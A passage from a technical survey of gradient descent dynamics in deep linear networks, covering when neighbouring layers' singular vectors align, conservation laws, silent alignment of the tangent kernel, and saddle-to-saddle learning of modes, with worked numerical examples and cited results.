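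Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that gradient descent with a large constant step size of 1/ε reduces the loss to ε in a number of steps that grows only as a power of ln(1/ε). The power depends on the margin and the rank of the data. The loss may oscillate at first, and the proof bounds how long this phase lasts. The proof covers single-layer logistic regression, which has no hidden layers that could become unbalanced during the oscillations.

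#### A case with a fast rate for deep networks

For deep linear networks, Lin and Zhang (2021), in *Directional Convergence Analysis under Spherically Symmetric Distribution*, obtained explicit rates by changing the data. Instead of a finite training set, they consider infinitely many inputs from a distribution that looks the same in every direction, such as a standard Gaussian. A unit vector v determines the labels, so that an input x has label +1 when v · x is positive. Some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, which makes the margin zero. If the layers start balanced, the angle θ between P and v follows

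d(cos θ)/dt = (c/π) ‖P‖^(1−2/L) sin² θ,

where c is the average length of an input's projection onto a plane (1.25 for a standard Gaussian).

The right side is never negative, so P always turns toward v. Depth affects the turning speed through the exponent of ‖P‖. With one layer the exponent is −1, so a longer P turns more slowly. With two layers it is 0, and the length does not matter. With three or more it is positive, and a longer P turns faster. For Gaussian inputs and ‖P‖ = 4, a small angle shrinks at a relative rate of 0.1 with one layer and 0.8 with four.

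For more than two layers, Lin and Zhang prove that the error 1 − cos θ eventually falls at least exponentially in t. For a single layer, their bound falls exponentially in √t. Their results hold for every starting direction except the one opposite to v, even if the network classifies nothing correctly at the start. In a simulation, they trained a four-layer network on random batches of 1,000 two-dimensional inputs, and its direction roughly followed the bound from their theorem.

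This is far faster than 1/ln t because of the inputs near the boundary. In a finite separable dataset, every example eventually has a large output, and its contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as that output grows. With a continuous distribution, the network classifies some inputs wrongly or only barely correctly until P points exactly along v. The combined effect of these inputs on P's direction does not fade as P grows.

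The layers in this setting are aligned exactly from the start, because balanced layers with one output all have rank one. The rate therefore applies only to data alignment. *Global Convergence Analysis of Deep Linear Networks with A One-neuron Layer* (2022) distinguishes the maximum-margin theorems that begin from zero classification error, which describe only the final phase of training, from the analysis of Lin and Zhang, which follows the direction from the first step but relies on its assumption about the data.

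## 2020: when alignment persists with several outputs or constrained layers

Ji and Telgarsky's theorem covers only networks with one output. With several outputs, each layer has to carry several directions at once, and alignment means that neighbouring layers share all of them. *Balancedness and Alignment are Unlikely in Linear Neural Networks* (Radhakrishnan, Nichani, Bernstein and Uhler, 2020), an early version of *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks*, shows when gradient descent can keep such a network aligned. Under the squared loss, this is possible only for special datasets.

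### Alignment as an invariant of training

In an aligned network, U_k = V_(k+1) must hold for all neighbouring pairs at once, so checking the pairs separately is not enough. For example, if W_2 is the identity, any orthogonal basis can serve as its singular vectors, so W_2 can be aligned with W_1 using one basis and with W_3 using another. But if W_1 and W_3 each have distinct singular values and U_1 differs from V_3, no single basis works for both.

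Radhakrishnan and colleagues call alignment an invariant of training if there are starting weights from which gradient descent reaches zero training error and, at every step,

- the network is aligned;
- the singular vectors of the middle layers, W_2 to W_(L−1), stay fixed;
- U_1 and V_L, the hidden-side singular vectors of the two outer layers, stay fixed.

The outermost vectors V_1 and U_L may still turn during training. If they also stay fixed, the network has strong alignment. The definition requires only one set of initial weights that works, but alignment must then last throughout training. It applies only to datasets that some linear network fits exactly.

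### The condition on the data

Let the inputs be the columns of a matrix X and the targets the columns of Y, so that Y X^T is the input-output correlation matrix C_yx and X X^T is the input correlation matrix C_xx. Theorem 1 concerns networks with at least three square layers of size two or more, trained with the squared loss. Alignment is an invariant of training exactly when there are orthogonal matrices U and V for which

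U^T Y X^T V and V^T X X^T V are both diagonal.

The columns of V must therefore be both principal components of the inputs and input directions of the task's modes. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues found that pretraining produces a decoupled initialization under this same condition.

To see why, substitute an aligned network into the gradient descent update. The update of a middle layer becomes

new W_k = U_k (S_k + η D E D') V_k^T,

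where D and D' are diagonal products of the other layers' singular values and E is the remaining error written in the network's outer singular vectors:

E = U_L^T C_yx V_1 − (S_L ... S_1) V_1^T C_xx V_1.

The vectors U_k and V_k stay fixed only if the bracket is diagonal, and since the layers have full rank, E must be diagonal too. The updates of the first and last layers then leave V_1 and U_L unchanged as well, so in this setting alignment implies strong alignment. Only the singular values in E change during training. The difference between E at two steps is therefore, up to sign, the change in S_L ... S_1 times V_1^T C_xx V_1. This difference must be diagonal, so V_1^T C_xx V_1 must be diagonal, and so must the remaining term, U_L^T C_yx V_1. Conversely, if there are orthogonal matrices U and V for which U^T C_yx V and V^T C_xx V are diagonal, a network that starts with U_L = U, V_1 =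 V and matching inner vectors stays aligned.

Suitable U and V exist exactly when C_xx and C_yx^T C_yx commute. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variances 4 and 1, and the correct map is [1 1; 0 1]. Then C_yx = [4 1; 0 1] and C_yx^T C_yx = [16 4; 4 2], which does not commute with C_xx = [4 0; 0 1], so no aligned initialization stays aligned during training. If the correct map is instead a rotation, C_yx^T C_yx = [16 0; 0 1], which commutes with C_xx, so suitable U and V exist.

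Whitened inputs always satisfy the condition, because the identity commutes with every matrix. This includes matrix factorization, where X is the identity and the network has to reproduce Y. Autoencoding also satisfies it, because the targets equal the inputs and U and V can both hold the principal components. In matrix sensing, the network has to recover an unknown matrix from single-number measurements, each made with a known measurement matrix. Matrix sensing satisfies the condition only if all the measurement matrices share their singular vectors.

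Generic regression problems do not satisfy the condition, because it requires X and Y to have the same right singular vectors. These vectors describe how the data vary across examples, and unrelated inputs and targets generally do not share them.

Networks with one output are the exception. Radhakrishnan and colleagues show that if the layers of such a network start aligned and rank-one, they stay aligned for any dataset and any loss that gradient descent can reduce to zero. The gradient of a middle layer is then a multiple of u_k v_k^T, so it changes only the layer's singular value. Of the singular vectors, only v_1 turns, which their definition of alignment allows. This result is weaker than Ji and Telgarsky's theorem, in which layers that start unaligned become aligned.

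#### What alignment buys

When strong alignment holds, each mode's singular values evolve independently of the other modes, as in the equations of Saxe and colleagues, and their product approaches the linear regression value. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that the error in each mode shrinks at least geometrically if the step size is small enough. For example, suppose a network has three layers and a mode has target strength 1 and inputs with unit variance. If the mode's singular value in each layer starts at 0.5, the largest step size that the theorem allows halves the error at least once every 64 steps. If the singular values start at 0.1, the theorem guarantees only one halving every million steps.

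If the data doesn't cover an input direction, gradient descent never changes the network's singular value in that direction, which stays at the product of the layers' starting singular values. If each layer starts at 0.5, this product is 0.25 for two layers and about 0.001 for ten. When the starting singular values are below 1, the product shrinks toward zero as depth grows, so an aligned network approaches the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm among those that fit the data.

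### Experiments with fully connected networks

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested three cases in which their theory gives no reason to expect alignment to last. All the networks had two hidden layers and trained with a step size of 0.01 until the loss fell below 0.0001. In the first case, X and Y were 9 × 9 random normal matrices, and the network had nine units per hidden layer and started aligned. In the other two, a network with hidden layers of 1,024 and 64 units learned to classify 256 linearly separable MNIST digits, once with the squared loss and once with cross-entropy, the multi-class version of the logistic loss. Alignment did not persist in any of the three cases. The theorem does not cover cross-entropy, so that run suggests that the restriction extends beyond the squared loss.

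The MNIST result does not necessarily contradict the finding of Saxe and colleagues that MNIST nearly satisfies the condition, because Theorem 1 requires the condition to hold exactly. For layers of unequal width, it must hold for as many directions as the narrowest layer has units, here ten. Any departure rules out permanently fixed singular vectors, and the theorem gives no estimate of how far the layers then drift out of alignment. The 256 images may also have had different correlations from the full dataset.

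The measure of alignment was the average dot product between corresponding columns of U_k and V_(k+1). It counts every pair of singular vectors equally, even pairs with tiny singular values. A fall in the average therefore shows that exact alignment has ended, but not how much of the weights' norm is wasted.

### Balanced layers turn together

By the conservation law, gradient flow keeps balanced weights balanced for any dataset. Balanced layers are aligned, so a balanced network stays aligned even on data that fail the condition in Theorem 1. This is consistent with the theorem because the theorem requires the inner singular vectors to stay fixed, whereas in a balanced network they can turn as long as U_k and V_(k+1) turn together.

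A two-layer network with whitened inputs shows how layers can stay aligned while their singular vectors turn. Let W_1 = W_2 = [2 0; 0 1], so that P = [4 0; 0 1], and let the target be [4 1; 0 1]. The remaining error has a single nonzero entry, which links the two directions. Gradient flow then changes W_1 W_1^T and W_2^T W_2 at the same rate, [0 2; 2 0], as the conservation law requires. The eigenvectors of each matrix turn at a speed equal to the off-diagonal rate divided by the gap between the two squared singular values. This speed is 2/3 of a radian per unit of time in both layers, so they stay aligned.

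Now let W_2 = [3 0; 0 1] and change the target to [6 1; 0 1], which keeps the error the same. The layers still start out aligned, but they are no longer balanced. The off-diagonal rate is 3 in both layers, while the gaps are 3 and 8. The singular vectors of W_1 therefore turn at 1 radian per unit of time and those of W_2 at 0.375, so the layers immediately lose their alignment.

Wendin and Altafini give the general result in their survey, where Proposition 31 compares three kinds of starting weights.

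| Starting weights | Definition | Under gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Neighbouring layers share singular vectors | Alignment is in general lost |
| Balanced | All imbalance matrices are zero | Stay balanced, and therefore aligned |
| Decoupled | Aligned, and the outer singular vectors match the target's | Stay decoupled, with all singular vectors fixed |

The proof that alignment can disappear assumes that the weights are neither balanced nor decoupled, and that an imbalance matrix Δ_k has distinct eigenvalues. At the start, the singular vectors shared by W_k and W_(k+1) are the eigenvectors of Δ_k. If the layers stayed aligned, their shared vectors would remain eigenvectors of Δ_k, which never changes. Because the eigenvalues are distinct, these eigenvectors are unique up to sign, so the shared vectors could not turn. But the gradient does turn them, because the outer vectors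 do not match the target.

The condition on the eigenvalues is necessary. If Δ_k is a multiple of the identity, every vector is an eigenvector of it, so W_k W_k^T and W_(k+1)^T W_(k+1) share their eigenvectors throughout training. In the example, a W_2 with squared singular values 9 and 6 gives Δ_1 = −5 times the identity. The squared singular values then differ by 3 in both layers, and the layers' singular vectors rotate together even though the layers are not balanced. The unbalanced start that Ghosh and colleagues use, with a last layer of zero, is another such exception.

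The survey's claim that decoupled weights always stay decoupled does not contradict Theorem 1, because Wendin and Altafini write the loss as the distance between P and a fixed target matrix. This amounts to assuming whitened inputs, which always satisfy the condition of Theorem 1. For other data, decoupled initial weights may not exist.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues conclude from Theorem 1 that gradient descent, unlike gradient flow, does not in general preserve balance. The conclusion is correct because finite steps change the imbalance by order η². But it does not follow from the theorem, because a network whose layers stayed balanced while their singular vectors rotated would also fail the definition.

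#### Nearly balanced networks with several outputs

Ordinary small random weights are only nearly balanced. Wendin and Altafini estimate how much misalignment this leaves when a layer has several large singular values. If the Frobenius norm of the imbalance matrix is at most 0.01 and two squared singular values differ by 1, the corresponding singular vectors of neighbouring layers are misaligned by at most about 0.4 degrees. If the squared singular values differ by only 0.01, the bound rises to 45 degrees.

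They simulated a network with five weight matrices, eleven inputs, four outputs and six units in each hidden layer. With initial weights near zero, the singular vectors of neighbouring layers moved toward alignment. With large initial weights, they showed no clear sign of aligning, although the network learned the same end-to-end matrix much faster. When the target's singular values came in two nearly equal pairs, the network moved toward alignment while learning the first member of each pair and away from it while learning the second.

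Corlouer and colleagues found that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent become more balanced relative to the size of their weights, mostly because the weights grow rather than because the imbalance shrinks. They measured this by dividing the norm of each imbalance matrix by the sum of the norms of W_k W_k^T and W_(k+1)^T W_(k+1). In two- and four-layer networks that started unbalanced, this ratio fell, but never to the level of networks that started balanced. Connections between different modes were negligible for most of training, except for a few that peaked while the network was learning a mode.

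### Layers with few free parameters

A convolutional layer moves the same small filter across an image, and each output is a weighted sum of the pixels under the filter. A 3 × 3 filter acting on a 4 × 4 image can be written as a 16 × 16 matrix with 256 entries, but only nine can vary independently, and many are always zero. Radhakrishnan and colleagues treat such a layer as a matrix restricted to an r-dimensional linear subspace of the k × k matrices. Gradient descent on the free parameters amounts to taking the ordinary gradient step for the whole matrix and projecting it onto the subspace.

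Theorem 3 shows that such layers usually have too few parameters to align. A network that fits the data exactly is not aligned if there are at least k examples, X and Y are generic, r < k − 1, and at least one layer is not a multiple of the identity.

The proof works by counting dimensions. In an aligned network, V_1 must contain the right singular vectors of the end-to-end matrix, which the data fix. For k = 16, specifying an orthogonal basis takes 16 × 15/2 = 120 numbers. A layer with distinct singular values has only one basis of singular vectors, up to signs and order, so varying the nine filter weights gives at most a nine-dimensional family of bases. Repeated singular values allow more bases, but even in the best case, where fifteen of the sixteen are equal, they add only 105 dimensions. The total is then at most 114, fewer than the 120 needed.

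The theorem covers only generic data, and this restriction is important. A stack of L such layers has 8L + 1 effective parameters, since only the product of the layers' scales matters, so it needs at least 32 layers to fit a generic 16 × 16 matrix. For shallower networks, the theorem holds only because no network, aligned or not, fits the data. Shallower networks could fit data generated by a small convolutional network, but those data are not generic.

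Radhakrishnan and colleagues apply the theorem to a convolutional autoencoder with 3 × 3 filters, trained on at least m² generic images of size m × m, with m ≥ 4. They conclude that the autoencoder cannot be aligned unless every layer is a multiple of the identity. However, the dimension count does not settle this case, because the end-to-end matrix of a perfect autoencoder is the identity, and any orthogonal basis can serve as its singular vectors.

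Their experiments cover cases outside the theorem, and alignment did not persist there either. One network was trained to factorize a random 4 × 4 matrix with Toeplitz layers, whose entries are constant along each diagonal. Each layer has seven free parameters, more than the theorem's limit, and without the constraint the task would meet the condition in Theorem 1. The other was a convolutional autoencoder trained on a single MNIST image.

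### What linear convolutional networks favour

Radhakrishnan and colleagues infer that alignment cannot explain in general why training prefers some solutions over others. Gunasekar and colleagues had already described a preference specific to convolutions. They studied single-output networks with convolutional layers followed by a fully connected last layer. Each filter is as wide as the input and wraps around its edges. Such filters have r = k, so Theorem 3 does not apply to them.

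Such a convolution multiplies each frequency component of its input by a number. The convolutional layers therefore all have the frequencies as their singular directions, whatever their filters, so they are always aligned with each other. Training changes only how strongly each frequency passes through. The last layer is a single vector that can combine many frequencies, so it need not align with the convolutional layers.

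The preference comes from the cost of a classifier p, measured as the smallest sum of squared weights that produces it. For a fully connected network with one output the cost is L ‖p‖^(2/L), which depends only on the length of p. For the convolutional network it is

L Σ_j |p̂_j|^(2/L),

where p̂_j is the strength of frequency j in p. With two input coordinates, the classifier (0.71, 0.71) uses one frequency, while (1, 0) uses two equally.

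| Layers | Fully connected, either classifier | Convolutional, one frequency | Convolutional, two frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.73 |

The second frequency increases the convolutional classifier's penalty by 41% with two layers and by 68% with four. With two layers, gradient descent on separable data converges in direction to the classifier that minimises Σ_j |p̂_j| among those with an output of at least 1 on every z_i. With more layers the minimisation problem is no longer convex, and Gunasekar and colleagues prove only that the limit is a stationary point of it. The theorems use the same assumptions as their fully connected result, plus one about the phases of the frequencies.

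They did not settle the case of filters narrower than the input, although most practical networks use them. They also left open the case of several outputs, where depth probably matters even without convolutions. Earlier results on matrix sensing imply that two fully connected layers favour a small sum of singular values, while a single layer favours a small Frobenius norm. They suspect that adding more layers strengthens the preference for few nonzero singular values.

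### Conservation laws for filters

Gradient flow conserves much less in a convolutional network than in a fully connected one. It keeps the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring filters constant, which gives one number per pair of neighbouring layers instead of a whole imbalance matrix. In *The Riemannian Geometry Associated to Gradient Flows of Linear Convolutional Networks*, Achour, Kohn and Rauhut (2025) show that these few numbers nevertheless determine more about training than the matrix does.

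Composing two filters on a one-dimensional signal works like multiplying polynomials. The filter (1, 1) followed by (1, 2) gives (1, 3, 2), just as (x + 1)(x + 2) = x² + 3x + 2. The only other ways to build (1, 3, 2) from two filters of length two are to swap them or to multiply one by a constant and divide the other by it. The conserved difference fixes that constant. A fully connected network can also rotate its hidden layer, and its conservation law does not fix that rotation.

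For signals with two or more dimensions, Achour and colleagues prove that, apart from exceptional filters, the end-to-end filter follows an equation that depends only on that filter and the conserved differences. In fully connected networks, the corresponding equation of Arora and colleagues requires balanced weights, and Achour and colleagues prove that it generally fails without them. For one-dimensional signals, their result requires each filter to move by more than one position at a time. Otherwise, the same polynomial factors can be divided among the layers in different ways, which can lead to different training.

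*Convergence of gradient flow for learning convolutional neural networks* (2026) uses conserved differences to prove that the weights stay bounded, and so that gradient flow on a linear convolutional network converges to a point where the gradient is zero. The proof covers one-dimensional signals and several losses, including the squared loss.

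## 2021: alignment before the loss falls, from small random weights

The results on when alignment lasts cover layers that start out aligned or balanced. Ordinary training starts from random weights, so neighbouring layers begin with unrelated singular vectors. But Saxe and colleagues found in 2013 that networks with small random initial weights roughly follow the learning curves of aligned ones. They do so because small weights align very early, before the loss visibly changes.

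### Why small weights line up

Take two layers, whitened inputs and the squared loss again, with τ = 1, and let a and b be the first and second layers' hidden vectors for a mode of strength s. Their rates of change contain terms of the form s times a weight, and terms that multiply three weights together. If the weights have a size of 0.001, the first kind is about 0.001 and the second about 0.000000001. Without the tiny terms, the equations are

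da/dt = s b

db/dt = s a.

All the competition between modes is in the terms that drop out, so each mode now evolves independently, whatever the starting weights. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

d(a + b)/dt = s (a + b)

d(a − b)/dt = −s (a − b).

The sum a + b grows as e^(st) and the difference a − b shrinks as e^(−st), so both vectors approach the direction of their initial sum. This direction is random, because nothing in the data favours one hidden direction over another. The conservation law still holds, because |a|² − |b|² equals (a + b) · (a − b), and the growth of the first factor cancels the shrinkage of the second.

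For example, let s = 1 and start with the perpendicular vectors a = (0.001, 0) and b = (0, 0.001). The table includes the cubic terms, which begin to matter around t = 5.

| Time | Angle between a and b | Learned strength a · b | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 15° | 0.000004 | 99.999% |
| 2 | 2.1° | 0.00003 | 99.995% |
| 4 | 0.04° | 0.0015 | 99.7% |
| 6 | below 0.001° | 0.075 | 86% |
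| 8 | below 0.001° | 0.82 | 3% |

By t = 2, the ratio of the difference's size to the sum's has fallen to e^(−4), or about 0.018, of its initial value, while the loss has not visibly changed. Starting with weights a thousand times smaller leaves the angles at t = 1, 2 and 4 unchanged but delays the fall in the loss, so the mode is half learned at t ≈ 14.2 instead of 7.3.

#### Competition in narrow hidden layers

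The linearized equations align a with b within each mode. For neighbouring layers to share all their singular vectors, different modes must also use perpendicular hidden directions. In a wide layer these directions are nearly perpendicular from the start, because random vectors with many entries almost always are. The typical cosine of the angle between two of them is about 0.03 with 1,000 hidden units, but 0.3 with ten. Since the linearized equations keep the direction of each a + b fixed, modes in a narrow layer keep overlapping until the cubic terms become important.

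Suppose the network has fully learned a mode of strength s_1 along the hidden direction r, while the vectors a and b of a weaker mode, with strength s_2, are still small. The competitive terms act on the parts of a and b that lie along r. The sum a + b changes along r at the relative rate s_2 − s_1, which is negative, and perpendicular to r at the rate s_2. If s_1 = 2 and s_2 = 0.5, the part along r shrinks at a rate of 1.5 while the rest grows at 0.5. The weaker mode therefore ends up with its own hidden direction and loses only the part of its initial size that lay along r.

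If the hidden layer has a single unit, there is no perpendicular direction, so the weaker mode decays to zero and the network keeps only the strongest one. This is the minimum that Baldi and Hornik identified for p = 1.

### Silent alignment

In 2021, Atanasov and colleagues named this effect silent alignment and described it using the tangent kernel K, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. Training is silently aligned if it has two phases. In the first, K is small and its shape (its eigenvectors and the ratios of its eigenvalues) changes while the loss stays nearly constant. In the second, K grows without changing shape, and the loss falls.

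For a two-layer linear network with one output, the kernel is

K(x, x') = x^T W_1^T W_1 x' + ‖W_2‖² x · x'.

The second term treats all input directions alike, so only the first can reflect the task. Let the target be s β · x, where β is a unit vector, and let the inputs be whitened. The first layer then grows only along β, and the two layers soon have nearly equal norms. The kernel becomes approximately

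K(x, x') = q(t) x^T (β β^T + I) x',

where q(t) is a number that grows in proportion to cosh(2st) early in training. The kernel is now twice as strong along β as along any perpendicular direction. It acquires this shape in a time of about 1/s, however small the starting weights are. If these have size ε, the loss falls only after a time proportional to ln(s/ε²)/s, so shrinking ε separates the two phases as far as one likes.

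Atanasov and colleagues track the size of their approximation errors but say they preferred transparency to rigour. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) give a sharper result for two layers with several outputs, deriving both time scales for networks whose dimensions all grow together.

#### The role of depth

With L layers and small starting weights, the conservation law keeps every layer of a single-output network close to rank one. Atanasov and colleagues show that the kernel then has the shape

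(L − 1) v_1 v_1^T + I,

where v_1 is the top right singular vector of the first layer. With whitened inputs, v_1 turns toward β early on. Each layer above the first contributes one copy of v_1 v_1^T, so the kernel is L times as strong along β as in other directions.

This explains why their measure of the kernel's alignment with the targets can stay far below 1 in a network that has aligned perfectly. For a network with L layers and whitened data with D input dimensions, the measure's final value is L/√(L² + D − 1). With 30 dimensions, that is 0.35 for two layers, 0.49 for three and 0.88 for ten.

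With three or more layers, the time to align and the time to learn both grow in proportion to ε^(−(L−2)) as ε shrinks, so smaller starting weights no longer make alignment happen earlier relative to learning.

Alignment still comes first, as a simplified model shows. Let every layer have size w, with s = 1, so that dw/dt = w^(L−1) while the output is small. Once the weights have grown tenfold, the initial imbalance is only about 1% of their squared size, and the layers are nearly aligned. The table gives the fraction of the time to reach w = 1 that this tenfold growth takes.

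| Layers | Starting size 0.01 | Starting size 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 91% | 90% |
| 4 | 99% | 99% |

In a three-layer network, alignment takes up most of the waiting time before the loss falls. When weights that started at 0.01 have grown to 0.1, their product is only 0.001, and the loss has fallen by 0.2%. This agrees with simulations by Atanasov and colleagues, who trained three-layer linear networks with 30 inputs and 50 hidden units per layer on synthetic whitened data. At every starting scale, the first layer aligned with β before the loss had halved, though both times grew in the same proportion as the scale shrank.

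With several outputs, the weakest mode must also align before the network learns the strongest. A mode of strength s aligns in a time of about 1/s, so for two layers 1/s_min must be much smaller than ln(s_max/u0)/s_max, where u0 is each mode's initial strength in the network. With s_max = 2 and u0 = 0.000001, the right side is 7.25. A weakest mode of strength 0.5 meets the condition because it aligns in a time of about 2, but one of strength 0.05 takes about 20, which is too long. When Atanasov and colleagues trained networks on all ten classes of whitened MNIST digits, alignment clearly preceded learning with two layers. Deeper networks learned the modes at widely separated times, and alignment preceded the fall in the loss less clearly.

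#### The link to kernel regression

Kernel regression predicts f(x) = Σ_i α_i K(x, x_i), with coefficients α_i chosen to match the training targets. Very wide networks with a suitable starting scale train in the lazy regime, where the kernel barely changes, so their final function is kernel regression with the starting kernel. Small starting weights lead to rich training, where the kernel changes a lot. Atanasov and colleagues proved that silent alignment still leads to kernel regression, but with the final kernel.

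Gradient flow moves the output on x at the rate Σ_i K(x, x_i) (y_i − f(x_i)). While K is changing shape, it is so small that the outputs hardly move. After that, K is a fixed kernel times a growing number, which changes the speed of the outputs but not their path. The network therefore learns the same function as it would have with the final kernel throughout, up to an error of order ε^L.

When a linear network has fewer training examples than input dimensions, a match between its learned function and regression with the final kernel is not evidence of silent alignment. From small starting weights, every such network learns the linear function with the smallest coefficients that fits the data. An appendix of the 2021 paper shows that regression with any kernel of the form A β β^T + I gives this same function, including the starting kernel, for which A = 0. The informative tests are therefore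 those on nonlinear networks.

The final kernel can still affect how well the network learns a new task. Atanasov and colleagues calculated the error of kernel regression on a second linear target after training on the first. If the two targets are similar, a larger A lowers the error when there are few examples, and A increases with depth.

#### Experiments with nonlinear networks

The main test used a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1. The kernel reached its final alignment with the labels at about t = 50, and the loss began to fall at about t = 300. On test images, the network's predictions closely matched those of kernel regression with the final kernel but not with the starting one. A network with 100 hidden units and a starting scale of 0.1 behaved similarly on 1,000 whitened images from two classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour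 photographs.

Atanasov and colleagues also trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network, with eight layers of weights on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images. They used Adam with a step size of 0.00001. The kernel finished aligning before it grew, and regression with the final kernel predicted the network's outputs well. However, the starting weights were small only in the later layers, where the scale was 0.3. The first layer's scale was 6.0 because smaller values there made learning less stable. The kernel they computed also ignores Adam's separate step size for each weight, so it is not exactly the one that governs the outputs.

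They also give a scaling argument for nonlinear networks. In a homogeneous network with L layers, the gradients of the output change faster than the loss, in relative terms, by a factor of order ε^(−L). Silent alignment requires this, but it also requires the gradients to finish changing direction before the loss falls.

### Inputs that are not whitened

The argument requires whitened inputs. Without whitening, the first layer initially grows along the input-output correlation C_xx β, but the final network must compute β · x. If β is not an eigenvector of C_xx, v_1 first aligns with C_xx β and later has to turn to β. In the earlier example with input variances of 4 and 1 and the sum as target, the correlation (4, 1) is 14 degrees from the first axis and β is at 45 degrees, so the first layer turns by 31 degrees while the loss is falling.

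When the data are not whitened, the kernel keeps changing shape during learning, which violates the definition of silent alignment. Atanasov and colleagues measured this effect in two-layer ReLU networks by partially whitening 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They raised each singular value of the image matrix to a power between 0, which whitens the data fully, and 1, which leaves the data unchanged, and trained with Adam at a step size of 0.005. As the power rose, the kernel took longer to align and the final kernel predicted the network less accurately, although it always did much better than the starting kernel. In the Wide ResNet, trained on 100 images without whitening, the loss also fell substantially before the kernel had finished aligning.

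The later turn was largely unexplored until Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) worked it out for one kind of data in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*. Their inputs have a large variance, 1 + ρ, along one direction, called the spike, and variance 1 along every direction orthogonal to it. The other parameter, A, is the cosine of the angle between the spike and β. The network has two layers and one output.

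In the early phase, both layers grow along a common hidden direction, and the first layer's input direction is that of C_xx β. Their size follows the same sigmoid as with whitened inputs, at a rate equal to the length of C_xx β:

√(1 + ((1 + ρ)² − 1) A²).

When this growth levels off, the network has reached the best multiple of its current direction. In the later phase, v_1 turns toward β. The equations for the first layer's strength along two directions, C_xx β and the perpendicular direction that leads to β, describe this turn accurately.

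In the main simulation, ρ was 20 and A was 0.3, with 30 inputs, 50 hidden units, 10,000 examples and a starting scale of 0.00001. These values give an early-phase rate of 6.4, compared with 1 for whitened inputs. The vector v_1 first settles 8.6 degrees from the spike, then turns 64 degrees to its final angle of 72.5 degrees. By the paper's equations, the early phase removes about 71% of the loss and the turn removes the rest.

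The loss does not plateau a second time before the turn. The first component is already large and directly increases the strength along the second direction, so that strength doesn't have to grow exponentially from a tiny value. How long the later phase lasts therefore depends on the data, mainly the variance along the second direction, and hardly on the starting scale.

The later phase disappears if ρ = 0, A = 0 or A = 1. In each case, β is an eigenvector of the input correlation matrix. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had found the corresponding condition under which a network with several outputs can stay aligned while its inner singular vectors stay fixed.

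The layers stay aligned during the turn. Watanabe and colleagues prove that, in the limit of small starting weights, all the large weights keep the same hidden direction throughout both phases. Only v_1 moves, so u_1 and v_2 stay matched while the network's alignment with the data changes. Their analysis covers only two layers, one spike and small starting weights.

### From saddle to saddle

With several outputs, a network that starts near zero learns the modes one at a time. The strongest mode grows fastest and moves the network away from the saddle at zero. Once the network has learned that mode, the others are still small, and the network is near another of the saddles that Baldi and Hornik described, where P is the best rank-one fit. The gradient almost vanishes again, and the loss stays on a plateau while the second mode slowly grows, until that mode moves the network away from this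 saddle too. Each learned mode adds one to the rank of P.

A theorem by Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, shows how close a two-layer network comes to rank one. It uses the linearized equations and random starting weights of size ε. When the weights along the strongest mode have grown to ordinary size, those along the second mode have a size of order

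ε^(1 − s_2/s_1).

The table gives this size for several ratios of the two strengths, leaving out constant factors.

| s_2/s_1 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.00003 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the second mode is much weaker than the first, the network passes close to a rank-one saddle. If their strengths are nearly equal, the second mode is almost as large as the first by this time, so there is no distinct rank-one stage unless ε is extremely small.

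#### What Jacot and colleagues proved and conjectured

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved the main result for deeper networks in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*. They draw random Gaussian weights once, multiply them all by a small number α, and study gradient flow as α goes to zero. Their theorem covers any depth and any twice-differentiable convex loss on P that is not minimized at P = 0, provided that the gradient there has a single largest singular value.

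In this limit, the weights leave the origin along the path of a network with one unit per hidden layer, embedded in the full network by a rotation of each hidden layer. Every layer on this path therefore has rank one, and neighbouring layers are aligned. As the path leaves the origin, v_1 and u_L are the top singular vectors of the gradient at P = 0, which for the squared loss are those of C_yx. The limiting path is balanced even if the starting weights are not.

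The theorem holds with probability 1 for up to three layers and with probability at least 1/2 for more. The guarantee is weaker for deeper networks because the proof doesn't rule out that they get stuck at the origin or at a connected saddle. Jacot and colleagues expect the probability to be 1 at any depth. The time to escape grows like ln(1/α) with two layers and like α^(−(L−2)) with more, so for α = 0.01 it is of order 5 with two layers and 10,000 with four.

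Gradient flow is then conjectured to visit a sequence of saddles of increasing rank until it reaches a minimum. A proof faces two difficulties. First, the network may approach the next saddle along a special direction from which it does not escape in the usual way. The random start rules out such directions at the origin, but not at later saddles. Adding a little noise near each saddle would remove this problem. Second, in networks with more than two layers, the loss near a rank-one saddle has a different shape from the loss near the origin because it curves upward along the directions the network has already learned.

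Proofs covering the whole training trajectory exist for simpler networks. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Pesme and Flammarion (2023) study two-layer networks with diagonal weight matrices on regression problems. They identify every saddle the network visits, and the times at which it jumps between them, in the limit where the starting weights go to zero. The network activates coordinates in succession until it reaches the solution whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values. The singular vectors of a diagonal matrix are the coordinate axes, so these layers are always aligned.

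The conjecture implies that training from tiny weights searches greedily for a low-rank solution. It first fits the data as well as a network of width one can, then as well as a network of width two can, and so on until the fit is perfect. Jacot and colleagues illustrated this with a four-layer network of width 100, trained to complete a 10 × 10 matrix of rank three from some of its entries. The loss had three plateaus, and the weights followed the path of the greedy procedure.

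#### How small the starting weights must be

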